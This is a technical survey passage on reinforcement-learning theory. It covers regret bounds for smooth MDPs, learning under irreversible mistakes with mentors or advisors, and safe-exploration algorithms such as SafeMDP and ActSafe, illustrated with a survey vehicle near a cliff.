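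Smoothness alone does not make these dimensions small. Maran and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of functions with smoothness of order ν is at most of order ε^(−d/(ν+1)), up to logarithms. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10⁸ for Lipschitz functions, the same as the number of cubes, and 100 for ν = 3. When they apply GOLF, a general-purpose algorithm, to smooth MDPs, its bound for d = 8 is useful only if ν is at least 12. General theories of hypothesis classes thus cover smooth MDPs, but their bounds imply slower learning than the bounds for methods designed for smooth MDPs.

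The fastest rates come from models with a fixed number of unknown parameters. For the linear-quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics, the regret grows like √K in every dimension d, multiplied by a factor polynomial in d. The learner must be told in advance that the dynamics are linear.

### Learnable from few samples, but hard to compute

Regret bounds are stated in terms of the number of episodes and don't account for the computation between them. Several of the strongest bounds are for algorithms that nobody knows how to run efficiently, including Legendre-Eleanor, GOLF and CINDERELLA. In each episode, CINDERELLA has to optimise the coefficients for all regions and all H steps together, because the most optimistic choice for one step depends on the choices for later ones. Ortner and Ryabko also leave open how to find their most favourable MDP efficiently, even after reducing the problem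 to finitely many intervals.

Legendre-LSVI is an exception, with a running time of order K²H. For a million episodes of 20 steps, that is 2·10¹³ operations, which an ordinary computer can do in hours. However, it requires the much stronger smoothness assumption.

Better algorithms may close some of these gaps, but not all of them. Daniel Kane and co-authors proved in 2022 that for some problems a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time. The proof relies on the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, solves 3SAT. In these problems the optimal values are a linear function of a few known features, the transitions are deterministic, and the number of actions is small. The MDP can encode a logical formula, as in the hardness proofs for POMDPs, so a learner that always ran in polynomial time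 could be used to solve 3SAT efficiently.

In 2024, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showed, under a cryptographic assumption, that learning to act well can be computationally harder than the prediction problem that goes with it. In their environments, the agent sees complicated observations, each of which determines one of a smaller number of hidden states. Even a learner with a perfect tool for making such predictions from data could not explore efficiently. Both constructions use discrete worlds without the smoothness that CINDERELLA requires, so they don't settle whether an efficient algorithm could match CINDERELLA's rate.

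## Proofs about learning when some mistakes are permanent

Without the crew and its winch, the vehicle can lose all its future reward through one bad choice. Suppose it starts at a fork in thick fog and has tried neither branch. One leads to a plateau, where it earns a point per step forever, and the other leads over the cliff. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

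A learner that goes left with probability p falls with probability 1 − p if the plateau is on the left, and with probability p if it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in at least one of the two worlds the learner expects to lose at least half of the available reward, however long it runs. Smoothness doesn't help, because a Lipschitz condition only lets the learner extrapolate from observations, and it has none of either branch. Waiting at the fork avoids the fall but also gives up the plateau.

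*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that even a class of two environments can be impossible to learn. The paper defines learnability for a single run without resets, with rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. A class is learnable if some policy, which may depend on the discount factor γ, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. Each of the two worlds is learnable on its own, since "always go left" is optimal in one and "always go right" in the other.

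Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon. An action leads into a trap if it lowers the best value still achievable in the limit γ → 1. A detour that loses a hundred points doesn't count, because the loss is a vanishing fraction of the reward over an infinite future. The definition measures avoidable loss rather than harm. For example, if a fair coin toss decides where the plateau is after the vehicle has chosen a branch, both branches have a value of one half. Neither is a trap, although the vehicle still falls half the time.

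### Assumptions that remove the problem

Most learning theory is set up so that permanent mistakes either cannot happen or do not count. Some results assume that the agent can be reset, or that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others, such as C-PACE's theorem, compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state, so earlier mistakes that left it in a bad state are not counted against it. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

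These assumptions change what the algorithms do. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. The problem extends beyond these algorithms. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Cohen and co-authors that any agent that becomes optimal in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

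Many papers call the assumption "ergodicity", but they don't all mean the same thing. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call an MDP ergodic if, under every fixed policy, the agent ends up in the same group of states wherever it started. They consider this quite restrictive and describe a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent can leave every bad state and reach the states that the best policy ends up in. The cliff example violates the weaker condition too, because the agent can't leave the bottom.

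Their delivery robot example shows that the route with the higher average reward per trip can earn less in the long run when a loss is permanent. Each delivery earns 100 points minus one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd that destroys the robot on 1 percent of trips, while the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

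### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption that the agent can always return home with a requirement that it remain able to do so. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. At each step, someone recalls the agent with probability 1 − γ. The agent's policy is δ-safe if, under this belief, some return policy brings it home after the recall with probability at least δ.

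Simpler definitions of safety don't work. A list of forbidden states isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent passes through a state. For example, a bridge that collapses on one crossing in five is acceptable to cross once at δ = 0.8, but not repeatedly. Requiring that a way back exist in every possible world isn't enough either. If the way home is the upper road in one world and the lower road in the other, and a wrong turn can't be undone, the agent needs to know which world it is in to be sure of getting home.

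Averaging the possible worlds into one model can be worse. Suppose the vehicle has a winch that either always works or never works, with equal probability. The averaged model treats each pull as an independent coin toss, so it puts the probability that at least one of ten pulls works at 99.9 percent, when the true probability is 50 percent.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove by a reduction from 3SAT that it is NP-hard to decide whether a δ-safe policy exists. They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. It does use the averaged model, but charges a penalty for every step whose outcome is uncertain:

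σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − E P(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the unknown transition probability and E averages over the belief. If total rewards always lie between 0 and 1, the averaged model's total after these penalties never exceeds the true expected total. Suppose the winch works with probability 0.99. In the averaged model, repeated pulls always succeed in the end, for a total of 1. Each pull carries a penalty of 2·0.99·0.01 = 0.0198, and the vehicle needs about 1.01 pulls on average, which leaves 0.98. The true probability of success is 0.99, so the bound puts the risk of failure at 0.02, twice its true value. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

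The agent then solves two standard planning problems, one to find the return policy and the other to find the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition. Where traps exist, this caution can speed up learning. In a simulation on a map of Mars, the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in craters. After 15,000 steps with δ = 0.98, it had reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 7,680. A rover without any safety condition reduced it by only 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater.

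The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the rover's belief. The belief must also link different states, so that the rover can learn about a slope before driving onto it, and smoothness is one source of such links. The published algorithm replans after every step and takes its current position as the new home, so δ limits the risk of each plan but not the accumulated risk of a mission. Moldovan and Abbeel don't bound how much reward the agent gives up.

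### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent observes a state x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take in x, and the agent takes it.

The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y in state x avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product

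μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. This is a much harsher measure than a sum. An average loss of 1/√T per round is a good result in ordinary learning theory, but over 10,000 rounds it would mean a 1 percent risk of disaster in each, and almost certain disaster overall. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the agent has to bring the average down to one in a million per round.

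Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to go to zero as T grows. The agent knows T in advance and is more cautious from the start if the run is longer, rather than getting safer as it goes along. It never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor.

To act without asking, the agent has to apply the mentor's earlier answers to new states. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. If π^m(x) is the mentor's action in state x, then for all states x and x′

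| μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If two states x and x′ are close, taking the mentor's action for x′ while in x is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for x. This property holds if the mentor is optimal and the payoff of every action is Lipschitz in the state, and its constant is then at most twice the Lipschitz constant of the payoffs.

Whether local generalization holds depends partly on how the mentor drives. On the windless track without a kerb, no finite L works for a mentor who drives right up to the edge, because an agent that starts even slightly closer and copies the move will fall. If the mentor on the same track always stops at least half a metre short, the agent can copy any move from up to half a metre away from where the mentor made it without falling. Local generalization then holds with L = 2 per metre.

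### Why some mentors are impossible to learn from

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization isn't sufficient. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the states are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the agent knows L and the whole sequence of states beforehand.

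The proof divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's borders to L/(2f) in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so an answer in one gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, a thousand questions, ten thousand sections and L = 1, the agent asks no questions in at least nine sections out of ten. There it guesses wrong half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess. Its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000. In general, f has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the total risk would not grow with T.

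This mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class Π that satisfies one of two conditions.

One condition is that Π has a finite VC dimension and the states are σ-smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which Π contains a policy for every combination of yes-or-no answers. For the rule "brake if the edge is closer than c metres", it is 1, because no choice of c makes the vehicle brake at eight metres but not at three. The states are σ-smooth if no region has probability greater than 1/σ times its share of the state space. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 1 percent of the track contains the next state with probability at most 10 percent. Smoothness excludes an adversary who picks exact positions. In an MDP it also excludes deterministic transitions, as did the assumptions in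 earlier sections that used noise to make values smooth.

The other condition places no limit on the states but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing states one at a time. This requirement is far more restrictive, and even the braking rule fails it, because the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely by always picking the midpoint of the range in which c may still lie.

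### When to ask

The algorithm combines a learner that makes few mistakes with a rule that keeps each mistake cheap. The learner is a standard method called Hedge, which gives a weight to every policy in a finite set that approximates Π. In each round the agent does the following:

1. With a small probability p, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
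2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the stored states, find the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If it is within the threshold, take the proposed action.

Suppose the proposal is to drive forward at 4.30 metres and the threshold is 10 centimetres. The agent drives only if the mentor once drove forward from a point between 4.20 and 4.40 metres, so a stored answer of "stay" at 4.29 metres doesn't help. If the agent drives and the mentor would have acted differently, local generalization limits the added risk to L times the threshold.

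For n state coordinates, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. On the track, n is 1. With constants set to 1, a run of a million rounds uses a threshold of 0.0001, and the agent asks some 100,000 questions. It disagrees with the mentor about a hundred times, which adds about one percentage point of risk in total. With six coordinates, it would ask in more than half of all rounds, and the bound on the added risk would be 35 percentage points.

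Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when there is no risk of catastrophe, it can also learn that class when there is, provided it can ask a mentor for help. This result requires local generalization. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy might be fatal, and they show that no agent can avoid every departure, even under the first condition.

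### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can often avoid disaster by staying parked. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can also get nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with irreversible actions and a single run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* shows that it can. It defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the agent goes over the cliff while the mentor reaches the plateau, the agent's regret is therefore nearly T, and nothing it does at the bottom reduces that regret.

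The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

- The starting point is a learner that sees the mentor's answer in every round. If Π contains the mentor's policy, such a learner makes only about log T mistakes. The first reduction lets it ask in k randomly chosen rounds and learn from those alone, which multiplies the number of mistakes by about T/k.
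- The second reduction adds the distance rule with a threshold ε. A mistake then costs at most L·ε, so the total added risk is about L·ε·T/k.
- The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that low added risk implies high reward.

Running the agent and the mentor side by side from the same state shows why the last step works. As long as the agent takes the mentor's actions, both can be given the same random outcomes and stay in the same state. By local generalization, now applied to the transitions, a mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L·ε in total variation. The chance that the two ever reach different states is therefore at most L·ε times the number of mistakes. If they do, the agent may lose all reward from then on, so the regret is at most T times that chance, plus the reward lost in the mistaken steps themselves.

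With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the number of mistakes is about T^(1/(2n+2)), and the chance of parting is about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Both the regret and the number of questions are then of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms and constants. For the vehicle on its track this is T^(3/4). A million steps would involve about 32,000 questions, and the agent would earn about 3 percent less than the mentor.

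The bound is very weak in higher dimensions. The average regret is about T^(−1/(2n+2)), so for n = 10, halving it takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. For a machine with six state coordinates, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take 10¹³ answers from the mentor, or 19 million years at one answer per minute.

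Still, Ortner and Ryabko's bound for worlds without traps has the same exponent. So in these worst-case bounds, most of the difficulty comes from the number of coordinates, and permanent mistakes don't make the exponent worse if the agent has a mentor.

### What a mentor's guarantee is worth

The comparison with Ortner and Ryabko makes the newer result look stronger than it is in one respect, because their learner competes with the best policy and this one only with its mentor. It never uses the rewards, so it cannot improve on what the mentor shows it. If the mentor drives off the cliff in one run out of ten, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues reply that the mentor may also be optimal, which makes their definition the more general one. In the 2024 paper they add that anyone with a high-stakes application should make sure that a mentor who is almost always safe is available, and perhaps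 give up the application if none exists. That is sound advice, but it means that the safety the theorem guarantees depends on the safety of the mentor, which someone has to establish by other means, whether the mentor is a human or a system.

The agent must also know the class Π in advance. Plaut and colleagues answer that learning theory usually assumes this, and list it among the limits that future work could relax. Hedge also needs a finite set of policies that approximates Π, and this set can be impractically large. By the formula in the 2024 paper, approximating a class of VC dimension 5 to within one part in a million may take about 10³⁸ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

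The requirement that distances track risk seems the hardest to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that compares spots by size will treat 3.1 millimetres as familiar after learning about 3.0. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one, not the encoding or L. But that distance has to reflect the jump, or the agent won't ask for help. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. Although the algorithm runs without L, the bound on the risk is proportional to L, so an engineer who doesn't know L can't say how safe the agent is.

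The proof also assumes that the mentor has one fixed policy for all states, though this assumption gets less attention. The agent's own actions may lead to situations that the mentor doesn't understand. The proof shows that this danger is limited because the agent rarely strays from the mentor's path, but only if the mentor's policy also generalizes locally in those situations.

### Learning to do better than the advisor

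Kosoy's own result requires less skill from the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor must be ε-sane, meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some ε. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies. An agent that always deferred to that advisor would do badly, but Kosoy's agent still approaches the optimum.

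The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and drops those that become too improbable. Like the Gaussian-process learner in the previous section, it regularly draws one at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead. At the fork, it therefore waits to see which way the advisor goes.

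With rewards scaled as before, the regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Halving the regret thus takes a horizon 16 times as long, regardless of the number of coordinates. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* states that the regret grows linearly with the number of states. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states, but it grows roughly like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and a large state space can make N very large. For example, if each of a hundred stretches of track may be firm or undermined, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds. The theorem covers only finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous MDPs.

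### Bayesian agents that expect the worst

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a mentored agent for general environments. It plans pessimistically, by considering unfavourable world models among those it finds plausible. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the proof shows only that the agent eventually performs as well as its mentor, and does not establish how quickly.

Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent, published in April 2026, is simpler and has a rate. It is a version of AIXI, so its state is the entire history and it needs no distance between states. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, with L large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a new plan and thinks it could lose a lot. Suppose L is 1,000 and its usual plan is worth 0.9. A new plan that would otherwise earn 1 is then worth trying only if its chance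 of ending in permanent −L is below about 1 in 10,000.

That fear of new plans comes from the universal prior, which gives weight to every short program, including one in which all goes well until the vehicle first drives onto ice and everything is terrible from then on. No experience contradicts this program until the vehicle drives onto ice. If the triggering event takes 10 bits to describe, the program keeps a weight of roughly 1 in 1,000, which is enough to matter if L is 1,000. If it takes 30 bits, the weight is roughly one in a billion, and L would have to be about a billion for the program to matter.

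A mentor takes over whenever the best plan's estimated value is −1 or lower. To learn what the mentors know, the agent also hands over control at random times, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period that slowly lengthens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove two things:

- In all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are nearly as good as under its best mentor. The exact exponent is slightly larger.
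- If a short program can recognise an event, the agent's own planning doesn't bring that event about before a mentor has.

The agent's safety depends on the second guarantee. The first would not rule out a fall on its own, because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current history. The second guarantee applies to a danger that has a short description and that the mentors have always avoided. If a mentor has ever driven to within half a metre of the edge, the guarantee no longer keeps the agent from doing the same.

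The rate does not depend on dimension, but the constants are large. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3), which for L = 1,000 exceeds the trivial bound T until about step 2·10²⁰. A larger L deters the agent from more kinds of event but makes the bound worse. The frequency with which mentors take control vanishes, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the published schedule has them in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

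AIXI isn't computable, so any real version has to replace the universal prior with a learned predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (October 2026) shows when, for a finite horizon, this replacement leaves the decision to defer unchanged. The ideal value must differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1)·b + ζ, where b bounds the total variation distance between the predicted and ideal distributions over whole trajectories, and ζ is the planning error. A large L makes the agent cautious, but it also makes the decision to defer sensitive to small prediction errors. With L = 1,000 and perfect planning, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same for a value one point away from the threshold only if b is below 0.1 percent.

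### When nobody can be asked

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round the agent observes an input and either acts, which may cause an irreparable loss, or does nothing. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. No state carries over between rounds, so the setting is simpler than an MDP. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true for an aircraft in flight.

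Sublinear regret is again impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe place to start exploring. An agent without a mentor therefore needs to start with a region it already knows is safe.

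## Proofs about exploring inside a known safe region

Suppose engineers have tested a patch of ground and know it can carry the survey vehicle. Nobody can tell the vehicle about the ground beyond the patch, but it can measure the ground it stands on. If the engineers also know how fast the ground can change from one place to the next, every measurement shows that some untested ground nearby is safe too. The vehicle can drive there and measure again, so the known safe region grows. The agent relies on a bound on the rate of change instead of a mentor's answers.

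### How one measurement extends the region

Let the safety value g(s) be the weight, in tonnes, that the ground at s could carry beyond the vehicle's own. The vehicle sinks where g falls below a threshold h, which is 0 here. The engineers know that g is 1 at position 0, and they assume that it changes by at most L = 2 tonnes per metre. Under that assumption, g can't drop below 0 within 0.5 metres, so the vehicle can safely drive that far. There it measures g and finds that, after allowing for noise, g is at least 0.7. It can then safely drive another 0.7/2 = 0.35 metres, to position 0.85.

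In general, a certified state s′ with lower limit l(s′) certifies a state s at distance d(s, s′) if

l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove by induction that such a rule is safe. The starting states are safe by assumption. If all the states certified so far are safe and the lower limits are correct, a newly certified state s has g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, so it is also safe.

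But if the true constant is 4, the safety value at 0.5 could be −1, and the vehicle could sink on its first move. A very large L avoids this but also keeps the vehicle from getting far. Suppose the safety value actually falls by 0.6 tonnes per metre, so the ground gives way beyond 1.67 metres. The table assumes exact measurements and a vehicle that can stop every ten centimetres.

| Assumed L | Certified by the measurement at 0 | Certified in the end |
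|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 2.0 m, including ground that gives way | – |
| 2 | up to 0.5 m | up to 1.4 m |
| 4 | up to 0.25 m | up to 1.1 m |
| 12 | up to 0.08 m | only the starting point |

If stops are a distance Δ apart, the region can no longer grow once the safety value at its edge is below L·Δ, because even the next stop then fails the test. An overestimate of L therefore slows the vehicle down and permanently puts some firm ground out of reach.

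### From SafeOpt to SafeMDP

Yanan Sui and co-authors introduced this kind of exploration in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning settings, such as those of a controller, without trying an unsafe one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes SafeOpt as starting from a set of safe settings and a known Lipschitz constant. The algorithm tests only settings certified as safe that might be the best or might help certify others.

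SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a vehicle has to drive. Firm ground is no use to it if the only route there crosses soft ground, and it is a trap if there is no way back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

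1. Measure the safety value in the current state.
2. Update a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ for every state. Set lower and upper limits at μ ± √β·σ, and keep the tightest limits found so far.
3. Certify every state that passes the test above, using the lower limits of the states already in the safe region.
4. Of these, keep only the states that the agent can reach in one step from the previous safe region, and from which it can return there through certified states.
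5. Find the states where a measurement as high as the upper limit would certify something new. Drive to the most uncertain one by the shortest safe route.

The algorithm stops when the uncertainty in all such states is below a chosen ε. Step 4 rules out traps, such as a firm ledge half a metre below the track that the vehicle can drop onto but not climb back from, which would pass the test in step 3. Turchetta and colleagues claim similar safety guarantees to those of Moldovan and Abbeel, who also required a way back, but with less computation, because SafeMDP checks safety and reachability separately.

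SafeMDP requires a finite set of states and known, deterministic transitions, so it must be known in advance where each of the vehicle's actions leads. Only the safety value is unknown.

### What the confidence limits assume

The limits in step 2 are reliable only if the true safety function isn't too irregular for the Gaussian process. Theorists usually express this condition with a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For a kernel k, this space contains all weighted sums of kernel "bumps", f(x) = Σ_i α_i·k(x_i, x), and the limits of such sums. The norm of f is given by

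‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i·α_j·k(x_i, x_j)

A function that changes sharply needs large weights of opposite sign, so it has a large norm. With the common Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2ℓ²), a function of norm at most B changes by at most B/ℓ per metre. If the length scale ℓ is one metre, a norm bound of 2 gives the constant L = 2 from the example. A function that drops from 1 to −1 within half a metre would then need a norm of at least 4.1.

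Turchetta and colleagues assume a known bound on this norm, a known L and bounded measurement noise. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits during the run is safe. With the same probability, SafeMDP finds every state that an explorer could certify by repeating steps 3 and 4 with safety values accurate to within ε. They call this complete exploration, but it can miss safe states because certification depends on L. In the example with L = 2, the firm ground between 1.4 and 1.67 metres stays uncertified.

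The δ covers the chance of unlucky noise but not the chance that the engineers set the norm bound or L too low, so a guarantee with δ = 0.01 doesn't mean the vehicle is 99 percent safe.

The theorem also requires very wide limits. It sets their width using β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about the safety function. After 100 measurements, with δ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1, the limits are at least 363 standard deviations from the prediction. The theorem doesn't cover the version that Turchetta and colleagues used in their experiments, where they set β to 2, which puts the limits 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction, and used L only in step 5.

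Murali and colleagues keep most of SafeMDP's scheme but replace the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements within a distance λ. The computation per update then stays constant, whereas for a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Their proof needs a known L but no norm bound. The average can be off by up to L·λ however much data is collected, because the measured quantity may vary within the averaging distance. As a result, the learned policy's value can fall slightly more than 2Lλ/(1 − γ) below that of the best safe policy. For the settings in their experiments (L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99), 2Lλ/(1 − γ) is 16 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

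### When the agent doesn't know how it will move

On loose gravel, the effect of an action on the vehicle may be hard to predict. Control engineers have long handled such problems with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a non-negative number that falls at every step until the system comes to rest, as the energy of a ball falls while it settles in a bowl. If the number falls everywhere in the region where it is below some level, a system that starts in that region never leaves it.

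Suppose the steering should halve the vehicle's deviation x from the lane centre in each step, but the gravel may shift it by up to 0.4·x² metres. The next deviation is then at most 0.5·|x| + 0.4·x², which is smaller than |x| when |x| is below 1.25 metres. Within that region |x| is a Lyapunov function, although nobody knows the exact dynamics. If data from driving there lower the bound on the shift to 0.2·x², the safe region grows to 2.5 metres. A computer can check the decrease only at finitely many states, so it again needs a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between.

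Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors based a learning algorithm on Lyapunov stability in 2017. According to *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm has theoretical guarantees for both safety and the number of samples it needs, but it assumes access to a simulator, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has to learn from its own experience.

### Optimistic exploration under pessimistic constraints

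ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, works with continuous states and actions in episodes with resets. It keeps a set of safe policies and a set of plausible dynamics, which contains every function within the confidence limits of a Gaussian process. In each episode, it picks the safe policy that could lead to the most uncertain states under some plausible dynamics. After enough episodes, it switches to maximizing reward within the set of safe policies.

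The theorem assumes that the dynamics have a bounded RKHS norm, the dynamics and costs are Lipschitz, the noise is Gaussian, and at least one safe policy is known at the start. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within a budget d in every episode.

This is a weaker notion of safety than SafeMDP's. If each collision counts as 1 against a budget of 0.1 per episode, the vehicle may collide about a hundred times in a thousand episodes. The engineers can't set the budget to zero, because Gaussian noise has a small chance of carrying the vehicle anywhere.

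ActSafe's rule for certifying a new policy resembles SafeOpt's. It takes the worst plausible cost of a policy already in the safe set and adds a term for how much the two policies differ, and the sum must stay within the budget. Part of that term is

T·C_max·L_f·‖difference in action‖/σ

summed over all T steps of an episode, where C_max is the highest cost per step, L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. With T = 100, C_max = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, even a budget of 0.1 with nothing yet spent allows the actions to differ by only about one millionth. The term also grows as the noise shrinks. It is another case where noise provides the smoothness, as with the total variation condition earlier.

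As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement for continuous states and actions. Their practical version requires only that the worst cost under all plausible dynamics stay within the budget. Its safety follows more directly, because the true dynamics are among the plausible ones. For tasks with camera images, however, the plausible dynamics are a handful of neural networks, and this argument would require one of them to match the true dynamics exactly.

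The theorem also guarantees a policy within ε of the best one in the region that ActSafe can reach from its starting policies. The required number of episodes is finite but contains the factor T⁶/ε², which is a trillion for T = 100 and ε = 1.

### One run without resets

*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. The agent learns unknown dynamics in one continuous run, starting in a known safe set where it can remain indefinitely under all plausible dynamics. It must also be able to move between any two states in the set without leaving it.

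Every plan must keep the agent within its limits and return it to the safe set under all plausible dynamics. Under at least one of these dynamics, the plan must also take the agent through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain. If the agent follows the planned path closely, it reaches that state and takes a measurement there. But the dynamics used in the plan may be wrong, so the agent may stray far from the path and never reach the state. In that case, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the measurements from that place improve it.

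How far counts as "far" depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics. If the model is accurate to within ε_c and the noise never exceeds η, the two paths can differ after h steps by at most

(ε_c + η)·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With L = 1.2 and 20 steps, noise of one centimetre alone can account for almost 1.9 metres. This is why the safety margin in the theorem has a lower bound proportional to the noise.

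The theorem assumes Lipschitz continuity, bounded noise, and a known bound on the RKHS norm of each component of the dynamics. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates a constraint and exploration ends after finitely many rounds. An extended algorithm stops earlier, once the best value that the agent can guarantee is close to the best value that still seems possible. Its final policy is then compared with the best policy that keeps the safety margin and that safe exploration could have found, and its value falls short by at most a constant times that margin.

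This guarantee covers every step, unlike ActSafe's budget. Bounded noise makes this possible by excluding the rare large gusts that Gaussian noise allows. The confidence limits are also much closer to the prediction than SafeMDP's. For a single component with norm bound 2, δ = 0.05 and the same amount of information as before, they lie about 4.8 standard deviations away instead of 363.

### Lipschitz constants without probabilities

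If transitions are deterministic and the agent observes them exactly, the guarantee needs no δ. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) assumes that when two actions are taken from two states, the resulting states differ by at most L_s times the distance between the starting states plus L_a times the distance between the actions. Suppose both constants are 1, and the vehicle has driven one metre forward from 4.0 and arrived at 5.0. If it then tries to drive 1.1 metres forward from 4.2, it will end up within 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres of 5.0. Each further observation gives another such range, and the true outcome lies where all the ranges overlap.

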